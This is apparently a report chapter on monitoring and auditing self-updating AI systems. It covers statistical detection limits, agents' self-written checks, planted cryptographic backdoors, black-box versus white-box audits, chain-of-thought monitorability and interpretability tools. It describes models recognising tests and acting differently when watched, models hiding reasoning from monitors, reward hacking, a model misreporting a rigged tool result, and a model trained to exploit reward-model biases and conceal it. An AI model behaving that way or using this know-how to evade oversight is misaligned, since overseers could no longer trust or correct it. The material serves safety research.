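Even with prompt and correct labels, a monitor of the overall error rate can miss an error that affects few people. Suppose a system makes errors in 5% of all cases but handles one particular group, 1 in 1,000 of the cases, correctly. An update then adds a rule that fails on everyone in this group. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.1%. For the rise of 0.001 to equal three standard errors, the number of labelled cases n must satisfy

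3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) = 0.001

which gives n = 9 × 0.0475 / 0.001² ≈ 430,000.

At 1,000 labelled cases a day, this takes about 14 months, during which the system fails about 430 members of the group. Even then, the chance of an alarm is about one half, since random variation is as likely to lower the measured rate as to raise it. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly and that nothing else changes in that time.

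A few cases are enough to detect the error if someone has thought of the group and monitors it separately. Even if the system used to be wrong about 1% of the group, the chance of three errors in a row would have been one in a million, and three members of the group arrive in about three days.

A computer can take over part of that work. If each record has 20 yes-or-no fields, combinations of three fields define 9,120 groups. With a normal error rate of 5%, checking three cases from each group would produce about one false alarm per round, and checking four would produce about one every 17 rounds. Searching thousands of groups is therefore practical, but it doesn't help with a group that no field describes, such as customers who write in a dialect or patients with a condition that nobody recorded.

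There is little evidence on how well operators' monitors perform in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it on a live system. According to the review, a recommendation model's accuracy can also stay stable while results for a protected group get worse.

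Waiting for more data helps only if the failure affects something the operator measures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, puts this formally. Let s be a failing state of the system and M the set of measurements in place. Then

d(s, M) = 1 if at least one measurement in M is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise.

By definition, the time to detection is infinite if d(s, M) = 0 and M stays the same. This helps distinguish two situations that can look the same to an operator. In the example above, the overall error rate rises, so an alarm eventually comes. When a lender refuses a whole group, its repayment records do not change, and another million loans to other people will not reveal the error. Unless the operator adds a measurement or has a person review the decisions, the error will come to light only when its harm becomes visible somewhere else.

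Bajaj calls a failure's invisibility incidental if the available signals would reveal it but nobody monitors them, and structural if no use of those signals would. The distinction depends on what counts as available. Bajaj classifies a bug in a widely used training library as structural, because the training curves looked normal while the library calculated updates wrongly. Yet a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. For someone who could read the code, a suitable check was available all along. (What any test from outside can miss, however many measurements it uses, is the subject of the next section.)

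In a collection of 36 verifiable public incidents, Bajaj found that 53% were silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because the collection cannot include failures that nobody discovered, and some of Bajaj's categories count as silent by definition.

### Checks that agents write for their own programs

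A self-improving agent could, in principle, add checks that raise an alarm when its program stops working, because it has information about what the program is supposed to do. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether agents write such checks.

In the experiments, an agent writes a program for a task, runs it, studies its failures and revises it. The finished program then runs on its own, without using a language model at every step. For some programs, the instructions require the agent to list what each rule relies on and to write a check for it that runs at every step. In all but one of the tasks, an alarm goes off once events have contradicted a check at least three times and more often than they have confirmed it. The agent keeps a new version of the program only if it performs the task better, so the process never rewards a good check.

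Three of the five tasks were games. Seaquest is an arcade game where a submarine rescues divers, Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In the fourth task, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers as traffic changes. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Gmail. Most of the programs came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers repeated parts of the study with Claude Code and five models with openly available weights, for a total of seven author models.

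The researchers then froze the programs and changed their surroundings. In one change, new servers took fifteen minutes to start instead of three. In another, Spotify dates put the day before the month. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes, and the researchers used only changes under which they judged the task still possible. They counted a program as failing if its average score over ten runs fell below half its original score:

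J(changed) < ½ × J(original)

The study counted the failure as missed if a detector raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results. This criterion counts only severe failures. An error affecting one case in a thousand would barely lower the score, so the study doesn't show how well the detectors would find such errors.

For comparison, the researchers used a simple outcome rule that raises an alarm when a run's success count is less than half the program's normal average. They also built an outside monitor that learns the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a program's statistics leave those ranges. The table gives the results for Codex programs that had their own checks. An alarm is needless if the program handled the change that triggered it.

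| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by outside monitor | Needless alarms, outcome rule | Needless alarms, outside monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 0% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not possible | 61% | Not possible | 40% |
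| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 7% | 100% |

In four of the five tasks, the programs' own checks missed at least half the failures. The other models did no better overall. Checks from six of them missed 65% of failures in service autoscaling, and checks from three missed 82% in AppWorld. Where a program could measure its own success, the one-line outcome rule did far better. The outside monitor also found most failures in three tasks, but it reacted to any kind of change and flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

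Craftax is the exception, but a weak one, with only eight failures across three programs. The programs' own checks caught all eight but also raised alarms for 32% of the harmless changes. The outside monitor was useless there because it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

In AppWorld, a program cannot observe whether its report is correct, so the outcome rule has nothing to measure. The outside monitor did poorly because it did not record the formats and identities that the changes affected.

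The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures and there were few programs outside Seaquest. When Cao and colleagues combined all programs written under the standard instructions and allowed for chance in the choice of programs and changes, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above one half. They had also chosen AppWorld's failure criterion after two earlier ones produced too few failures. To guard against bias, they fixed the criterion in writing and repeated the test with 16 new programs. The new programs' checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

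Two standard drift detectors also missed many of the failures when applied to task progress in Seaquest. CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the normal level, missed 67% of them, and EWMA, an average that gives more weight to recent results, missed 46%.

A correct check can miss a total failure, as happened in one Seaquest program. The check tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one after the submarine touched a diver. A change then made nearby divers swim away, so the submarine never touched another diver and the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, and no alarm went off in any of the ten games.

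The records contained evidence of the failure, since the check had stopped producing confirmations, but an operator who logs only failed checks would not have that evidence. The researchers used normal runs to learn how often events usually contradict each check, and an alarm based on those ranges still missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When they added how often events usually confirm each check, the miss rate fell to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of ordinary runs. They had chosen the settings on the same data, but the rule also worked on Codex programs that they had not used to choose them, where it missed 11% to 20% of failures. For the six other models, it still missed 48%.

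The agents could usually repair the failures that their checks had missed. The researchers called the agent back after each failure without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include failures in programs that had no checks. Weaker models were less reliable, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B could repair few failures in service autoscaling. Repairs can also cause new errors. In AppWorld, one of Codex's 58 repairs left a program with less than half its original score under the original conditions. This happened in 40 of 181 repairs by three openly available models.

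To measure the harm from missed alarms, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments in which something changed before day 4 and the program failed. They expressed task success as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change.

| What calls the agent back | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 37% |
| The program's own checks | 46% | 56% |
| The outside monitor | 81% | 83% |
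| An immediate call on the day of the change | 86% | 83% |

Making the repairs perfect but keeping the programs' own checks added only one to three percentage points, so for Codex, the delay in calling for a repair mattered much more than the quality of the repair. The outside monitor's needless alarms reduce its advantage when repair sessions are expensive. In service autoscaling, when the researchers included changes that the programs coped with, the monitor remained better than the programs' own checks until one session cost as much as 3.7 days of normal work.

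Much of the problem came from the standard instructions for Seaquest, which did not mention that the program would later run alone. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check could bring the agent back for repairs, and that an alarm in the unchanged game would bring it back unnecessarily. With this paragraph, new Codex programs missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. All 16 contained a new kind of check, which tested whether rescues were still happening often enough. Without these checks, the programs would have missed 70% of failures. However, false alarms rose from 6% to 10% of ordinary games.

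In AppWorld, the same explanation reduced Codex's miss rate from 95% to zero, with no false alarms on ordinary days. These programs could not directly verify a report, so they obtained the same information in different ways and checked that the answers agreed. For example, a filtered list should match what the program gets by filtering the full list itself. The researchers had wrongly predicted in writing that Codex's checks would still miss many failures in both tasks.

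Asking for more checks did not work. When the researchers asked Codex to write a separate monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the monitor missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of ordinary games. Explaining what the checks were for did not help every model, either. In AppWorld, the explanation lowered Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate only from 94% to 84%. The miss rate rose from 86% to 100% for gemma-4-31B and from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5, although the 51% was misleading because half of Mistral's original programs raised an alarm every day. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent's checks work because the instructions ask for them. Cao and colleagues recommend causing failures on purpose and reporting what share of them the system detects and how often it raises false alarms.

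## What cannot be found without access to the internals

Monitoring outcomes reveals failures only after they occur in use. An operator can also look for failures in advance by sending the system test cases and checking the answers, which requires only black-box access. But passing every test rules out less than many people expect.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of cases, and the operator tests n cases chosen independently and at random from real use. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

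(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean tests, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, and at a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the operator would need three million clean tests, each with an answer that somebody had checked.

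The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But any failures the tests missed could all affect the same people. If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 random tests include none of its members, and the system could then fail for everyone in the group while passing every test.

The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of recent language models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. This need not change a model's behavior, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, 3/n limits only its failure rate in tests.

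After an update, the count of clean tests starts again from zero, because the operator ran them on the old version. The old result remains useful if the operator can limit how much the update changed. If the new version gives a different output on at most a share c of cases, then

new failure rate ≤ 3/n + c.

An operator with only black-box access to both versions can estimate c by sending them the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This takes little effort because it requires no correct answers. If 300,000 comparisons show no difference, c is at most 0.001%, and the bound rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%. (Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum falls to 90%.) Useful updates usually change far more outputs than that. If one changes 2%, the bound rises to about 2.1% unless the operator checks the changed cases separately. A system that updates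 every night needs a new comparison every night, and the values of c add up.

### Different rules with the same test score

Testing more cases of the same kind lowers the bound only for that kind of case. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They found such models in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models with nearly the same test score could behave very differently on cases unlike the training data, even when they differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

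Ten yes-or-no fields allow 1,024 different inputs. If an operator's records cover 1,000 of them, 2^24 rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, or about 17 million, agree on every record and differ only on the other 24 inputs. The operator cannot tell from the records which of these rules a model has learned. Most real systems accept far more inputs than anyone could record.

Suppose a hospital's emergency ward prints a small label on its X-rays and treats sicker patients than other wards. A network that has learned to look for the label may score as well on the hospital's records as one that has learned to recognize diseased lungs, but it will start to fail if the ward stops printing labels. A tester with black-box access could find the error by covering the label and resubmitting the image, but only after suspecting that the label matters. White-box methods can sometimes show which part of the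 image the network uses before anyone suspects the label.

Each time a system retrains, it may learn a different rule that fits its data, while its test score hardly changes. If an operator covered the label in March and the network passed, that result is only weak evidence about the version in use in April.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

A good guess is enough to expose the error in the X-ray example, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that guessing cannot expose some planted faults. In their setting, a customer pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. The company can plant a *backdoor*, a fault that lets anyone with a secret key control the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

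The theorem says that for any model f, the company can make a version g with a backdoor such that every efficient testing program T with black-box access satisfies

|P(T reports a backdoor in g) − P(T reports a backdoor in f)| ≤ ν(k).

Here k is the length of the secret key. "Efficient" means that T's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, and ν(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. With a long enough key, T is therefore practically as likely to report a backdoor in the clean model as in the faulty one. T also has practically no chance of finding any input on which the two models differ.

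The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. Websites and software updates depend on such signatures to show where they come from. The result also holds only for efficient testers, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible input.

If the theorem's assumption holds, no efficient black-box test can certify that a model from an untrusted source has no hidden fault. The theorem is about sabotage, and it does not show that ordinary learned errors are this hard to find. A simple black-box test could have exposed the asthma rule, for example.

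This theorem does not cover a tester who can read the internals, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a few training methods. These methods transform the data in fixed, randomly chosen ways and then learn from the result. Even if the company must use the customer's data and training algorithm, it can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with the full architecture, weights and training data. White-box access therefore does not guarantee detection. The proof does not show that white-box inspection of modern language models is hopeless, because the methods that produce them are much more complex. A customer could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers and confirming that the company used them, but that requires control over the training as well as access to the trained model.

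An outsider who plants bad examples in a self-updating system's data has much less control than the company in the theorem. As its title indicates, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack the same cryptographic protection.

### Auditing a model that its owner will change

An audit of a complex system can take months, and the owner may want to update the system before the audit ends. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask when an auditor with only black-box access can reach a conclusion that will still hold after the update.

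Their main example is *statistical parity*, a measure of how differently a model f treats two groups:

μ(f) = |P(f approves | group 0) − P(f approves | group 1)|

If a lender approves 60% of men and 52% of women, μ is 0.08. A lower μ means the approval rates are closer to equal, but the model may still approve the wrong people.

The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the model's decisions and does not need to know what kind of model made them. The owner then announces a class F of models it may switch to, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor estimates μ for the current model and looks for members of F that would leave μ unchanged.

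In a *weak* audit, the auditor has to find only one such model. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its value of μ must be within a tolerance ε of the best match that F allows. In a *strong* audit, the auditor has to find every model that preserves μ to within the tolerance, and include no others. A strong audit therefore gives the owner the full range of acceptable updates rather than a single replacement.

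Both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class. For a weak audit, the number of cases needed is roughly

(18 / ε²) × ln(8|F| / δ)

where |F| is the number of models in the class. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a class of 1,000 models requires about 86,000 cases, and a class of a million models about 136,000. Listing many possible updates in advance is therefore fairly cheap.

Most useful classes are infinite, because a weight can take any value in a continuous range. The standard measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label yes or no in every possible combination. Straight lines that divide points on a plane have a VC dimension of three, and they can label three suitable points in all eight ways. Ajarra and Basu count combinations as one if they treat the two groups in the same way, which reduces the eight to five. They call the resulting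 measure the SP dimension and prove that a weak audit is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. The number of cases required grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε².

If the VC dimension of a class is infinite, neither a weak nor a strong audit is possible. This prevents audits of few individual network designs, because a network with a fixed number of weights normally has a finite VC dimension, but it does prevent audits of a class that contains networks of unlimited size. Even when the dimension is finite, a strong audit of an infinite class is generally impractical. Ajarra and Basu instead draw a sample of models from the class and estimate what share preserves μ.

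Tests of this method used COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records, and a set of student records. The original model was a logistic regression, and the owner planned to replace it with either a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the estimates of μ were off by about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student records. These are small problems with clearly defined updates, so the results give little indication of how the method would work on a large language model.

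The guarantee depends on the owner announcing the class. Without an announcement, the auditor would have to allow for any model, and that class has an infinite VC dimension. A bank that refits the same logistic regression every month can easily announce its class, but the operator of an agent that writes its own tools or copies them from the internet may have no basis for announcing one. Even with an announced class, an auditor with only black-box access cannot confirm that the next model belongs to it, and needs the internals or a trustworthy record of the update. The guarantee also covers only the property the auditor measured. An updated model could refuse a different set of good borrowers even if μ stayed at 0.08.

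In a 2022 paper by Yan and Zhang, the auditor knows from the start which class the current model belongs to and picks a set of test cases on which the owner may not change the model's answers. This protects the audit result against manipulation, but Ajarra and Basu point out that fixing these answers almost determines the whole model, so the owner can change hardly anything else. The rule could suit a model that should stay the same during an audit, but it would prevent a self-updating system from learning. Ajarra and Basu allow real updates but rely on the owner's announcement.

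### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access. One of them, "outside-the-box" access, covers information about how people built and use the system, which an auditor could have without access to the weights.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
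| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets and searches for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Searches guided by how close the system came to failing |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Faster searches, study of what the model represents, tests of dormant abilities |
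| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, details of use and the developer's own test results | Tracing an error to its source and choosing tests that the developer did not run |

Gradients account for much of the difference in speed. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. For an image with a million pixel values, a black-box tester could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, which takes about a million queries. A tester with the weights can calculate it in one pass through the network and back. The advantage is smaller for text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches compete well on language models. Even there, black-box and gradient-based searches tend to find different failures.

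White-box access also lets an auditor test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's harmful output, a black-box tester may see only the blocked result and never learn that the model produces harmful answers. An auditor with white-box access can also retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a few new examples undid most of a language model's safety training. Operators of self-updating systems have a particular reason to run this test, because an ordinary update could accidentally have the same effect.

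The internals can sometimes provide evidence that an error is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can find examples of this, but if n tests find none, the auditor has only an upper bound on how often it happens, such as 3/n. Casper and colleagues suggest trying to predict from the activations whether the user has revealed a conservative or a liberal view. If no program can do this, the model probably isn't using the information. That is stronger evidence than clean answers, but the search could also have failed because the program tested for the wrong pattern.

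For some errors, outside-the-box information matters most. An auditor could not have learned from the pneumonia models' outputs or weights why the asthma rule was dangerous, because the danger came from how hospitals treated patients with asthma. In a self-updating system, the equivalent information includes the data used for each update. Without it, an auditor may find an error without being able to tell where it came from.

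*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits on the grounds that they show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also use black-box tests and object only to relying on them alone.

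Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a leak could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without taking a copy of the weights. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors submit programs that run on it, which they could first develop on a mock version. But some results, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and they call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open problem.

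Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, does comparable work at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can restrict what auditors disclose, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors are, because competitors regularly try to hire them. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about secrecy, but stolen model weights could do harm that a contract could not undo.

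Cost is harder to dismiss, because visits are expensive and understanding a large network's internals takes expert time that a small operator may not have. Access to the developer's code and documents can reduce the expense, since an auditor may otherwise spend weeks or months finding settings that work for retraining. Casper and colleagues do not estimate the total cost or show how many more errors inspecting the internals would uncover, although other researchers have since compared black-box and white-box tools on models with planted faults.

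### Written reasoning as a partial substitute

Many recent language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A person or another program can read this text without understanding the model's weights. If the refund agent wrote that customers give better ratings after refunds and that it would therefore offer one, a reader could spot the learned error in the first case. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

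Operators cannot always read a model's full reasoning, and a summary can leave out the sentence that reveals an error. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the documentation of several AI companies in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but showed neither by default for some of its models.

Even the full text is an incomplete record, because the model computes its answer from activations and writes down only part of that computation in its chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor recognizes the harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned early that changes in training could make the text less informative. Even training that rewards only the final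 answer can alter the reasoning, because the same weights may produce both.

By the end of 2026, there was evidence that the text models write was becoming less useful for overseeing them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only those that would take about six. For problems up to the 40-minute level, the absence of written steps no longer shows that the model did little reasoning.

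AISI also found that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning contains when explicitly instructed to, though they have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for tasks that require long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

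In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write when reasoning. Models reasoned better without writing if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

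The finding about control matters for self-updating systems because many of them learn from the results of their own actions or from examples they write themselves. Learning this way could make later errors harder to see in the chain of thought, even if it improves the system's work. But Wang and colleagues studied how developers build models and did not measure this effect in systems that update during use.

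*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at reasoning they don't write down. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction to keep the reasoning readable, because predicting text well is a basic aim of language model training.

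They may be able to recover some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before someone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The team tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, each for a different reason, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. But a text can predict an answer well without giving the reason for it. A chain of thought that listed a patient's asthma and then predicted survival would score well on this measure, and a reader would still not learn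 that the prediction depended on intensive care.

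## Reading learned rules inside a neural network

A model can leave a reason out of its written reasoning, but it always computes activations to produce an answer. In most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total for every *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The total is a list of several thousand numbers that a person cannot interpret by reading them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or an angry customer. All their methods require white-box access.

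### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes for harmful requests. The recipe starts with prompts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and records the activations x at one layer. An ordinary statistical fit then finds weights w and an offset b that make the score

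w · x + b

high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones. (The dot stands for a weighted sum.) For a new prompt, the activations go in and a single score comes out. The weights define a direction, and the score depends only on how far the activations extend along it.

A probe needs a few hundred labelled examples to train, and it takes so little computation that an operator can run it on every request. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Agents that learn from a proxy reward, like the one that offered unrequested refunds, are good candidates for such a probe.

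But somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A hospital could train a probe for asthma only after suspecting that asthma mattered. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. To test for this, Tsatsos used prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On these, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On a second set of 2,474 prompts, the advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

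### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns a list of features, often called a dictionary, from the activations themselves. Researchers collect activations h from a large amount of text and train a small network to rebuild each h from a few features:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f is a list of strengths, one per feature, that are zero or positive. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes

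L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of all features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose one description of an activation uses two features with a total strength of 4 and leaves an error of 0.5, while another uses twenty features with a total strength of 9 and leaves an error of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 1.0, so the short description wins. With λ = 0.05, they are 0.7 and 0.55, and the long one wins. (Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

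The dictionary describes each activation as a short list of active features, but the features have no names. A person or a language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a label, which can be wrong. The dictionary may lack a feature for what an auditor needs to find. It also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its description of each one is incomplete.

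### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives a question, such as "What language is this text in?", in a prompt with an activation inserted where a word would normally go, and it answers in plain words. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer. One dataset uses conversations that open with an instruction, such as a request to talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle learns to recover the property set by that instruction, in this case the topic, from activations later in the conversation.

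An oracle lets an auditor ask about almost anything, but the question can suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may guess that it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording of the questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but invented explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

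### Natural language autoencoders

The same team, at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe activations without needing a question. It consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* writes a text z from an activation h, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

h → z → ĥ

Training the two together minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

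FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. A copy produces nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

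The rest of training did not use the summaries. The verbalizer described new activations, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from these descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial way of writing. The finished NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

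This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

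The team also measured how informative the explanations were, using five tests in which the researchers knew something the activations should contain. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small, such as the Opus score on a classification test, which rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that training makes the explanations more informative. But a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that an NLA can find things a careful reader of the text would miss.

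#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it wrote in that language, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that the model had learned the behaviour from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

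In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before the tool returned a result and then used its own. They mentioned deception only at the token with the misreported answer. The team therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

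The audit also looked for signs that the model recognized tests and might therefore behave differently in use. The team sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses were counted in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned an evaluation in its own text. The rate was 26% on a standard set of software problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

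Nobody can directly check what a model "believes", so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to be more realistic. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA output contained fewer signs that the model recognized the test than its written reasoning did, apparently because the NLA was applied to only 50 of several thousand tokens and often missed the relevant passage. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but a rate of 16% does not mean the model recognized 16% of the tests.

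#### The auditing benchmark

For a test with a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a planted-behaviour model, a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviours, which was that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

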